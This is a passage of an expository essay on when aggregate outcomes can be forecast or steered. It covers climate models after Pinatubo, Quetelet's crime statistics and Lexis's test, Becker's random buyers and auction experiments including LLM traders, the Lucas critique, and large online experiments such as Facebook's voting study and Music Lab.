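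Hansen, Sato and colleagues (1996), in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, and Parker, Wilson and colleagues (1996), in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, compared the model with what happened:

| | Model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest cooling at the surface | about 0.5 °C, late in 1992 | about 0.5 °C, in mid to late 1992 |
| Northern winters of 1991–92 and 1992–93 | cool | about 0.4 °C warmer than in the model |
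| Stratosphere | warmed by a few degrees, but briefly | warmed by a few degrees until early 1993 |
| Later 1990s | return to record warmth | new record in 1998 |

The model was crude even for its time. Each grid box stretched almost 900 km from north to south, and the simulated ocean could not produce an El Niño. The model could not have forecast any individual storm in 1992, but it predicted roughly the right amount of global cooling at the right time.

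Its errors had different causes. The stratosphere stayed warm longer than in the model because the modellers had assumed the wrong droplet sizes, based on measurements after El Chichón, and so had described the push itself incorrectly. The winters were mild because changes in the winds warmed Asia and North America. Those changes may have been a response to the eruption that the model could not represent, or internal variability, which is largest in northern winters.

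A news report in *Science*, *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, concluded that the result validated at least one component of the models that predict greenhouse warming. This limited claim is fair because the test covered only the climate's quick response. Hansen, Sato and colleagues note that cooling over a year or two depends only weakly on how much the climate would eventually warm under a lasting disturbance. A model could therefore predict the cooling after Pinatubo correctly and still be wrong about warming by 2100.

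### Too much cooling, and El Niño's part in it

Pinatubo was a single eruption, so chance could have made the forecast look better or worse than it was. Hansen, Sato and colleagues therefore averaged the temperature changes after the five eruptions since about 1880 that had dimmed sunlight the most. The average cooling peaked at only 0.25 ± 0.1 °C, whereas simple models typically gave about 0.5 °C for eruptions of this size.

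Newer models have the same problem with Pinatubo. Mann and colleagues found that the eruption caused the largest mismatch between models and measurements in recent decades. In the years after it, the real world was as warm as the warmest of their simulated histories.

El Niño probably accounts for much of the difference, since one was developing as Pinatubo erupted. If the timing was a coincidence, the extra warmth is part of I, and the models may have F right. If tropical eruptions help cause El Niño, the warmth is part of F, and the models lack part of the response. A 2003 study co-written by Mann found evidence for such a link in tree rings, corals and other natural records of past climates, but in 2020 Dee and colleagues found no consistent link over the last thousand years.

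Down To Earth's *Volcanic eruptions lower capacity to make near-term climate predictions* reports that researchers used a model to "predict" past decades, both with and without the eruptions of 1963, 1982 and 1991. The model correctly predicted warming in the tropical Pacific when the eruptions were left out, but wrongly predicted cooling when they were included. This suggests that the model's response to eruptions is wrong in that region, but three eruptions are too few to show whether eruptions caused the warming.

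### Was the record of 2024 surprising?

In 2024 the global temperature exceeded the previous El Niño record, from 2016, by about 0.25 °C. Some climate scientists thought the known causes could not account for the warmth. Gavin Schmidt and Zeke Hausfather wrote a *New York Times* article titled "We Study Climate Change. We Can't Explain What We're Seeing." In 2025 Terhaar and colleagues estimated that the jump in sea surface temperature in 2023 and 2024 was a one-in-512-year event, although they called it "unlikely but not unexpected".

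Mann and colleagues used their split of the record to test this. They fitted a statistical model to I for the years up to 2022, generated 40,000 artificial histories of internal variability, and added each one to F. On average, about 12% of these histories were at least as warm in 2024 as the real world. The figure ranged from 4% to 19%, depending on the temperature data and the set of climate models. By the same method, the chance of reaching that year's record temperature was about 14% for 2016 and 2.5% for 1998. When they left out human influence, none of the 40,000 histories reached the temperature of 2024.

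The figures of 12% and one in 512 conflict less than they seem to, because Terhaar and colleagues estimated how unusual the jump was, while Mann and colleagues estimated how unusual the level was. A long La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, had kept the years before 2023 cool for their time, which made the jump larger without raising the level. The groups also disagree about method. Terhaar and colleagues removed all variations slower than 40 years before estimating the noise, and Mann and colleagues object that both F and I contain fast and slow variations.

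A chance of 12% means the record fits the models, but it doesn't rule out a small extra cause. For example, cleaner shipping fuel has reduced the sulphur that reflects sunlight over the oceans. Mann and colleagues estimate that this caused less than 0.03 °C of warming by 2024, and with noise of 0.1 °C, their test could hardly have detected twice that much. They also acknowledge that faulty ship measurements during the Second World War may have inflated their estimate of the noise, which would make 2024 look more ordinary than it was.

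### Thirty methods and one history

In *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)*, Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026) organised a blind test of how well 30 methods, from simple curve fitting to neural networks, could separate F from I. Participants could train their methods on ensembles from five climate models. They then received ten unlabelled records for 1950 to 2022. Nine were single runs of climate models, and one came from observations. The organisers could check each answer for a simulated record against the average of that model's ensemble.

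Most of the methods did better than simply treating all the observed change as forced. Wills and colleagues then compared what the successful methods found in the real record:

| Change from 1950 to 2022 | Estimated forced part |
|---|---|
| Global surface temperature | 0.89 to 1.07 °C of warming |
| El Niño region of the Pacific, compared with the global ocean | between 0.27 °C of cooling and 0.10 °C of warming |
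| Slow swings in North Atlantic temperature | anywhere from almost all to none |

The first two ranges cover the middle two-thirds of the estimates. The estimates agree closely on global warming, but they differ even on the direction of the forced change in the tropical Pacific, and they do not settle the Atlantic question. The two most extreme estimates for the Atlantic came from versions of the same method that differed only in whether they counted one or two slow patterns as forced. The choice of method is enough to explain why earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about the Atlantic.

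The methods can agree and still be wrong. They all used the same observations, so the ranges leave out measurement errors. Methods that had learned patterns from climate models also tended to find those patterns in the real record. For rainfall and air pressure, some methods reduced their errors by predicting almost no forced change, which is a safe guess when the noise is large but is of little use to a planner.

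### When an intervention has a forecastable effect

An intervention in a chaotic system can have a predictable effect on a suitable aggregate if it is large compared with the system's internal variability or lasts long enough.

A weaker push can still be detected if it lasts longer. Pinatubo's cooling was about five times the usual noise in the global temperature, so it stood out within two years. Greenhouse gases add warming equal to only about a fifth of that noise each year, but the warming accumulates and stands out after about fifteen years. An eruption that cooled the world by 0.02 °C for a single year would never stand out in one record. Researchers would need to average the effects of about a hundred such eruptions to detect the cooling.

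A lasting change requires a sustained push. By 1994 the effects of Pinatubo had become less evident, and in the simple equation with ρ = 0.5, only about 3% of a single push remains after five years.

The choice of aggregate can matter as much as the size of the push. The 1815 eruption of Tambora blocked several times as much light as Pinatubo. The following summer, killing frosts struck the northeastern United States in June, July and August, but Hansen, Sato and colleagues report that temperatures in some other regions hardly changed or even rose. Someone who had known the size of the eruption in advance could have forecast with some confidence that the world would be colder, but not that every country would have a colder summer.

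By contrast, a brief, tiny push changes individual weather events without changing their odds. In the thirty-run ensemble by Kay and colleagues, changes of a hundred-trillionth of a degree altered all the later weather. Someone who made such a change in the real atmosphere would affect every storm for the rest of the century, but could not know whether it would make a given winter in New York warmer or colder. Choosing a push that had the desired effect would require the detailed forecast that chaos makes impossible.

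Systems near a threshold are an exception. If the Atlantic circulation were close to the threshold between its strong and weak states, a modest, brief addition of fresh water could make a lasting collapse more likely. Forecasters could predict the direction of that effect, because fresh water makes the surface water lighter and less able to sink. But they would have to know that the circulation was near the threshold, which is very hard to establish.

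Forecasting a response also requires knowing what the push will be. Penn State's *Validating Climate Models* describes three projections of greenhouse warming that Hansen presented in 1988, each assuming a different path for future emissions. His model could estimate how the climate would respond to each path, but the path itself depended on people, whose behaviour can change when a government starts to rely on a pattern in it.

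## Long records of human behaviour: from Quetelet's crime tables to economic forecasts

In the 1820s France began to publish yearly statistics of its criminal courts. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, searched them for laws of human behaviour, much as astronomers work out a planet's orbit from many imprecise observations. He expected the totals to repeat from year to year, though he did not expect to predict who would commit a crime.

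### The budget of crime

Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831, translated in 1984) gives these figures for the assize courts, which tried serious crimes:

| Year | Defendants, crimes against people | Defendants, crimes against property | All defendants | Share convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 1,907 | 5,081 | 6,988 | 62.2% |
| 1827 | 1,911 | 5,018 | 6,929 | 61.1% |
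| 1828 | 1,844 | 5,552 | 7,396 | 61.5% |
| 1829 | 1,791 | 5,582 | 7,373 | 60.7% |

From this, Quetelet forecast that in 1830 the courts would again try about one person in 4,463 and convict 61 in 100 of those tried. He was less confident about 1831 and beyond. Even the sentences hardly changed, with about 280 people a year going to forced labour for life and 1,050 for a limited term. He called this a budget that the French paid more regularly than their taxes. The French lawyer Guerry found the same constancy in the court statistics.

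The tables cover only crimes that reached a court. Quetelet admitted that his conclusions would be worthless unless the ratio of known crimes to all crimes stayed nearly constant. He argued that it would, as long as police, victims and criminals kept behaving as before, but he had no way to check.

MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* (2006) reproduces a passage from 1835 in which Quetelet concluded that society prepares the ground for crimes and that the criminal is only its instrument. He found this comforting, because the same effects follow only from the same causes, and a society can change its institutions. His data contain a possible example. The Low Countries used the French criminal code, but judges decided the verdicts there instead of juries, and they convicted 84% of defendants in 1826 and 85% in 1827. A conviction rate can therefore be steady from year to year and still depend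 on something a government could change. Quetelet would not say whether the judges were harsher or the prosecutors more careful about whom they accused.

### The quarrel over free will

The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle went further in his *History of Civilization in England* (1857) and took the steadiness of suicide counts as evidence against free will. About 240 Londoners killed themselves each year, and over several years the number stayed between 213 and 266. Buckle argued that in a given state of society a certain number of people *must* end their own lives, and that each person only carries out what general laws require.

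The steadiness of the total is poor evidence that people's choices aren't free. Suppose each of London's two million or so residents decided freely and independently, with a tiny chance of suicide, and the expected total was about 240 a year. By the 1/√N rule, the actual total would typically differ from that by about 15, which is roughly the regularity that Buckle found. Choices that weren't free would produce it too, since molecules, which have no will, show the same kind of regularity, so the records can't show whether the choices were free.

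They can, however, test the idea of a quota. If some law fixed the number of suicides or crimes, the total would vary *less* than it would if the events were independent.

### Lexis's test

In the 1870s the German economist Wilhelm Lexis devised a way to measure this. He divided the actual spread of a yearly series by the spread expected from independent events with a constant chance. Such events would give a ratio near 1. A ratio well above 1 means that the chance itself changes or that something affects many people at once, while a ratio well below 1 would suggest a quota.

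For the French conviction rate, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Over the four years, the courts convicted 61.4% of defendants, and they tried about 7,170 people a year.
2. If every verdict were independent, the yearly rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.614 × 0.386 / 7,170), or 0.57 percentage points.
3. The four actual rates have a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points.
4. The ratio is 0.65/0.57, or about 1.1.

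For a count of rare events, the expected standard deviation is simply the square root of the average count. That gives these results for the French tables:

| Series, 1826–29 | Lexis ratio | Consistent with independent events? |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction rate | 1.1 | Yes |
| Defendants, crimes against people | 1.3 | Yes |
| All defendants | 2.9 | No |
| Defendants, crimes against property | 4.1 | No |

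With only four years of data, independent events would give a ratio between about 0.3 and 1.8 95% of the time, and both 2.9 and 4.1 are well above that range. The number of defendants in property cases rose by more than a tenth between 1827 and 1828. A rise in the price of bread, for example, could have pushed many poor people towards theft at the same time, or the police may have become more active.

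*Lexis, Wilhelm*, an encyclopedia entry, repeats the economist John Maynard Keynes's complaint that Quetelet and others had asserted the stability of such figures with little evidence. Lexis tested whether social series varied as much as independent events would. Most varied more, and he found no sign of quotas. The main exception was the proportion of boys among newborns, which passed the test. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an old textbook, also says that this proportion varies between periods almost exactly as it would if births were independent, but it cautions that passing the test doesn't prove independence. The economist Bortkiewicz, in *Die Theorie der Bevölkerungs- und Moralstatistik nach Lexis* (1904, translated in 2019), counted the test among Lexis's achievements, but the statistician Alexander Chuprov later rejected it.

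Even the sex ratio at birth fails Lexis's test if the numbers are large enough. *A statistical study of the sex ratio at birth* found that over nearly a century in England and Wales there were between 1,032 and 1,060 boys for every 1,000 girls, with the highest value just after the First World War. The standard deviation was 5.7. With roughly 750,000 births a year, independent births would give a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the Lexis ratio is also about 2.4. Yet the series typically strays from its average by only about half a per cent. A series can fail Lexis's test badly and still be very easy to forecast, because the test measures whether the parts vary independently, and a large population makes even a tiny shared change visible.

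### Random buyers on a budget

Independence is only one possible source of regularity. In 1962 the American economist Gary Becker found that the limits on what people can afford are another.

Economists usually explain the *law of demand*, that people buy less of something when its price rises, by assuming that buyers weigh up their options rationally. Becker replaced them with buyers who choose at random from everything they can afford. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short general proof. Suppose each household has a budget I and spends a random share α of it on bread, which costs p a loaf, and the rest on something else. It then buys αI/p loaves. If the average share is ᾱ, the average household buys

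ᾱI/p loaves,

which falls whenever p rises.

Suppose 10,000 households have £20 each and spend a random share of it on bread, with every share from nothing to everything equally likely. At £2 a loaf they buy an average of 5 loaves each, and at £2.50 they buy 4. A single household's purchase is almost unpredictable, with a typical error of nearly 3 loaves at the lower price. The typical error of the average is only 0.03 loaves, so the one-loaf drop caused by the higher price is easy to see.

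Peck's proof works for any spread of shares, but its weak point is the assumption that the spread is the same at both prices. If bread is a necessity, poor households may spend a larger share of their money on it when its price rises.

*The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes Becker's opposite case of "inert" buyers, who try to repeat their last purchase. When bread becomes more expensive, those who bought a lot of it can no longer afford as much, while the others buy the same amount as before, so the total falls again. The economist Israel Kirzner accepted this reasoning but objected that it takes prices as given and doesn't explain how the market arrives at them.

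### Random traders in an auction

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, simulated a market in which the traders set the prices. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, explains the design with a small example. Buyers value five units of a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain from trade is largest, at 15, when the three highest-value buyers deal with the three lowest-cost sellers. If the buyer at 10 deals with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses, but the total gain is only 5.

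Gode and Sunder's traders were programs that made random offers in a *double auction*, where buyers and sellers both call out prices and only the highest bid and the lowest asking price stand. When the programs could offer any price, the market performed badly. When Gode and Sunder stopped them from trading at a loss, the market achieved close to 100% of the possible gain. Under this rule, buyers who value the good highly tend to make the highest bids and sellers with low costs tend to ask the lowest prices, so they usually trade first.

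Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction rather than from the traders' intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. A real auction can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but it can't stop them from paying more than the good is worth to them, because it has no record of that value. Refusing to trade at a loss therefore takes a little rationality from the traders. Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices in the simulations never settled down. Their typical spread was 8.5, compared with 1.7 in experiments with people. They are right on both points, and the second matters for forecasting because the total gain was predictable even though the price of the next trade was not.

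More intelligent traders can do worse. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran a double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all language models instructed to maximise profit. Average gains ranged from 36% to 91% of the maximum, depending on the model and the round. Markets of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, never averaged more than 67%, while its smaller version reached 91%. The larger model's traders kept improving their offers a cent at a time instead of closing a deal. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws the lesson from Gode and Sunder that outcomes depend mostly on market structure. The language-model result weakens that lesson, because the auction's rules were much the same and the outcome still depended heavily on which model was trading.

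### How little rationality guarantees

Although irrational people can produce regular totals, rationality does not guarantee them. In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this for *excess demand*, which is what people want to have minus what they already own. Even if everyone is perfectly rational, total excess demand can respond to prices in almost any continuous way, provided there are at least as many people as goods. The only other restrictions are that doubling every price changes nothing, and that what people want to have must be worth exactly as much as what they own.

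An example with two people shows how the law of demand can fail. A farmer owns 100 sacks of wheat and a weaver owns 100 rolls of cloth. Each sack and each roll costs one coin. The farmer always wants one roll of cloth per sack of wheat, and the weaver always wants three rolls per sack.

| Price of wheat | Sacks the farmer keeps | Sacks the weaver wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 50 | 25 | 75 |
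| 2 coins | 67 | 20 | 87 |

When the price of wheat doubles, total demand for wheat can rise, because the higher price makes farmers richer and they spend part of the gain on wheat.

This doesn't contradict Becker, because his buyers have a fixed amount of money. But it does mean that rationality alone can't explain why real markets aren't usually so perverse. The explanation must also include facts about who owns what. Quah's *The Aggregate Weak Axiom in a Financial Economy through Dominant Substitution Effects* gives one set of conditions sufficient for total demand to behave well. The first is that everybody owns the same mix of goods, in larger or smaller amounts, so that price changes don't shift wealth from one person to another. The second is a mild limit on how people's attitudes to risk vary with their wealth.

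### Forecasting deaths and recessions

Life insurers have relied on steady death rates for more than two centuries. A company with 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying within the year, should expect about 1,000 deaths, with a typical error of 31 if the deaths are independent. If deaths in the United States were independent, the annual total would vary by only 0.06%, but between 2015 and 2019 it changed by up to 2.5% from one year to the next. A forecaster who repeated the previous year's total would still have been off by less than 3%. In 2020 this method would have failed, because the COVID-19 pandemic helped to raise the total by almost a fifth, from 2.85 million to 3.38 million. An epidemic raises the risk for many people at once, so having more customers doesn't protect an insurer against it.

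Forecasts of recessions have a much worse record. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year. This happened 153 times, or in 12% of cases. The average forecast of private economists performed as follows:

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
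|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The economists' forecasts from April of the year before were right about whether output would grow 1,150 times out of 1,306. Always predicting growth would have been right 1,153 times. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were about as poor. When output fell, the early forecasts were too high by nearly 6 percentage points on average. Forecasters lowered their predictions as bad news arrived, but too slowly.

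Later reports also found that economists forecast recessions poorly. An economist named Brigden reviewed IMF forecasts since 1988 and found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns, even by the spring of the year in which they occurred (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). That is a lower share than An and colleagues found, probably because Brigden's count covers many more small countries. According to Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, US forecasters usually predicted recessions only after they had begun, and in 2022 they predicted a recession that did not happen.

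Government action probably doesn't explain why forecasters miss so many recessions. If governments often prevented the recessions that forecasters predicted, the records should contain many false alarms, but there were only eight in the earliest forecasts. An and colleagues found that forecasters also miss strong booms, and they lean towards a lack of information as the explanation. The economy also has more ways to magnify a disturbance than death rates do. One death seldom causes another outside an epidemic, but a firm that cuts its spending reduces the sales of other firms, and the largest firms can move national output by themselves.

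### When people respond to a policy

Even a regularity that has held for a century may disappear when somebody tries to use it. The American economist Robert Lucas made the best-known argument for this in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*:

1. Governments used models whose equations linked aggregates such as inflation, spending and unemployment. Economists estimated the numbers in these equations from past data.
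2. To compare policies, they changed the policy in the model and kept all the other numbers the same.
3. But those numbers summarise the decisions of millions of people, who decide partly by what they expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do.
4. When the government adopts a new policy and people come to understand it, their expectations change, and so do their decisions.
5. The numbers in the equations therefore change too. However well a model fits the past, it can give the wrong answer about a policy that nobody has tried.

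The argument does not undermine ordinary forecasting while the policy stays the same, but a new policy is the kind of intervention that can end a summary's closure.

Lucas's main example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips had found, in almost a century of British records, that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Suppose, however, that the true relationship is

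unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation).

Surprise inflation lowers unemployment because, for example, firms mistake a general rise in prices for greater demand for their own products and hire more workers. If people have long expected inflation of 2%, years with 6% inflation will have only 3% unemployment in the records. If a government relies on these records and holds inflation at 6% to keep unemployment at 3%, people will come to expect 6%. The last term is then zero, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

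Something like this happened in the United States. From 1961 to 1969, unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%, much as the old pattern implied. By 1975, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%. A sharp rise in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 would have increased both, so the case is not a clean test. But the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off would vanish once people came to expect inflation, which makes the evidence considerably stronger.

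Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not alter, such as preferences and technology. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that preferences alone imply very little about totals. The modeller therefore has to add assumptions, often by treating a whole country as one consumer, and those assumptions may also fail.

*Goodhart's law* is a related warning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when an authority uses them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Quetelet's tables would be just as vulnerable. If a minister rewarded police chiefs for lower crime figures, the chiefs could record fewer thefts, and the ratio of known crimes to all crimes would no longer be constant. This can happen even if nobody's expectations about the future change, as long as somebody gains by changing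 the number.

### Regularities that survive use

Some regularities don't depend on what people expect. A government can announce a petrol tax and explain its purpose, and drivers with the same income still can't buy as much petrol as before. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), an essay on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, argues that Becker's result rests on the institutions that stop people from spending more than they have, however they make their decisions. As long as those institutions last, the result should still hold when governments base policy on it. Physical limits are firmer still. Insurers have used tables of death rates for generations without changing the fact that people die, though they do have to watch for customers who know that they are ill.

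This reply to Lucas is sound but limited. Econlib points out that Becker's argument works only for constraints that directly change what people can choose. It applies to a tax but not to a campaign that makes driving unfashionable. People's budgets also predict the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. If petrol rises from £1.50 to £1.80 a litre, random buyers who spend the same average share of their money on it will buy a sixth less, but drivers who have to get to work may cut back much less and spend less on other things instead.

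A plan that relies on people running out of money is therefore safer than one that relies on their continuing to be surprised. Many regularities fall between these two cases. National records seldom show how well each would hold up under a new policy, because the policy usually reaches everyone at once and its effects are mixed with those of whatever else happened that year.

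## Controlled experiments on large crowds

A website can test a change by showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users. If the groups are large, they start out almost identical on average, so any later difference much larger than chance would produce must come from the change to the page.

### A message to 61 million people

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed a reminder to vote to nearly every adult American who opened the site. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) divided the users at random into three groups. About 60 million saw a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million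 of these users in public voting records.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw nothing. About four of every 1,000 people who saw it voted when they otherwise would not have, and nobody can say which four. The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

A study of ordinary size would have missed such a small shift. If about half of people vote, a comparison between two groups of 1,000 has a typical error of 2.2 percentage points, nearly six times the effect. Detecting it reliably takes about 260,000 people in each group.

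Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The second figure is less certain. For each close friend who saw the message, a user became 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, but chance alone could produce a figure of up to about 0.17. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. It found a direct effect of 0.24 points, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.44, and estimated 90,000 extra voters directly and 180,000 through close friends. The effect was positive and roughly the same size in both experiments, but the range in the second is so wide that a campaign could have counted only on gaining some votes, not on a particular number.

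*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a more controversial Facebook experiment, on mood. For one week in January 2012, the researchers changed what 689,003 people saw of their friends' posts. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The researchers calculated that even a tiny effect would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across the site. The experiment measured only word use, so it can't show whether people felt worse or just matched the tone around them.

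The users did not know about the experiment. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

### Rich data about single lives

No experiment has tested whether Facebook could have identified the four extra voters in each thousand if it had known enough about everybody, but the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well rich data predict what happens to individuals. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave 160 teams these data and, for half of the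 families, six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries, many of which used modern machine learning.

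The average grade was much easier to predict. With samples of this size, the average in one half of the families should match the average in the other half to within a few hundredths of a grade point.

The challenge doesn't prove that individual lives are unpredictable in principle. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and the surveys missed a great deal, including everything that happened after the child turned nine. Individuals are also quite predictable in some respects. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it answer a survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own two weeks later. But predicting people's settled opinions is easier than predicting an eviction six years ahead, or whether a particular message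 will change someone's mind.

### Guessing which push will work

To plan a shift in an average, somebody has to know which push will produce it. Experts are often bad at guessing this.

Internet companies routinely run *A/B tests*, in which some users see version A of a page and others see version B. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested had good results, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10 to 20% had good results. Presumably somebody had expected each idea to work. Managers at Bing also underestimated a good idea, leaving an employee's proposal for a small change to advertisement headlines untested for more than six months. When an engineer tested the change, it raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United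 States alone.

These success rates may understate the experts' skill, since a company that has tested its pages for years has already made the obvious improvements. *Megastudies*, which test many interventions on one population at once, allow a fairer comparison. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues tried 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Nearly half of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one paid a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Outside forecasters, including professors and professionals in behavioural science, could not predict which programmes would do best.

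Experts do better when the task is simple and the differences are large. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would work at a key-pressing task under various incentives. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results.

Language models can now make such forecasts too. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer in the role of many different imaginary Americans, and compared the average answers with and without each intervention. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. For unpublished studies,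 which the model could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. The model exaggerated the size of the effects, and it was much less accurate on a set of megastudies. But far more capable models now exist, so these results probably understate what AI can do today.

A company that can run a trial doesn't need much foresight. It can test twenty headlines on 1% of its users and then show the winner to everyone else. The winner will usually do a little worse than it did in the trial, because the best of twenty results tends to be partly luck. Otherwise the method works well as long as the remaining users respond as the first 1% did, but they may not if they can see what others have chosen.

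### Eight versions of one music chart

In 2004 and 2005 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues ran Music Lab, an experiment that created several copies of a small music market. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, who could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*).

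The researchers ran the experiment twice with different people. Each time, about 1,400 participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The design resembles a climate ensemble, but with chance differences between visitors instead of tiny differences in temperature.

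Seeing other people's choices hardly changed the total. In the first experiment, participants downloaded an average of 1.2 songs in the eight worlds and 1.1 when they chose alone. In the second, the figures were 1.4 and 1.5. But it greatly changed how individual songs fared. Salganik (2008), in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, gives the downloads of "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky in the eight worlds of the first experiment:

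| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 15 | 10 | 18 | 40 | 14 | 25 | 37 | 28 |

The average over the eight worlds is 23 downloads, which closely matches the 22 expected in a group of this size from the rate at which people who chose alone downloaded the song. Counts in individual worlds did not match their independent taste as closely. They vary by 11, whereas they would typically vary by about 5 if listeners in the worlds had chosen independently, so the ratio in Lexis's test is about 2.3.

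The differences grew because popular songs attracted more listeners. In the second experiment, the worlds listed songs in order of popularity. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that almost half of the participants listened to whichever song was at the top, while only about 5% listened to a song in the middle. A song that got a few early downloads by luck could therefore keep its lead. The stronger influence made success more unequal in every world, and the results for each song differed between worlds by about 50% more than in the first experiment. The increase in differences between worlds is less certain, since chance could produce one that large about 6% of the time.

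More participants would probably not have helped, because the differences had largely levelled off by the time each world had about 700 participants.

Quality still mattered. The songs people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the songs they liked least rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that there are limits to predicting hits "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This is convincing for someone who must choose a hit before the market opens, as a record company must. It is less convincing for someone who can watch the first few hundred downloads, and it doesn't apply to someone who can tamper with the counts.

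Salganik and Watts tested such tampering in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. In two worlds they inverted the chart, so that the least popular songs seemed the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs eventually recovered. The sensitivity that made the outcome hard to forecast also made it easier to steer, as in a magnet near its critical point.

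The false charts also reduced downloads, by about the same amount both times. By Salganik's totals, people who saw the true chart downloaded an average of 1.44 songs each, while those in the two worlds with false charts downloaded 1.09 and 1.10. The website's owner could have forecast this drop of about a quarter without knowing what any visitor would do.

Which results carry over to a new crowd depends on how that crowd differs from the earlier one. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Success was about as unequal as before, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half of the chart in six of the eight earlier worlds. With the new listeners, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

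### Persuasion by AI, and how much tailoring adds

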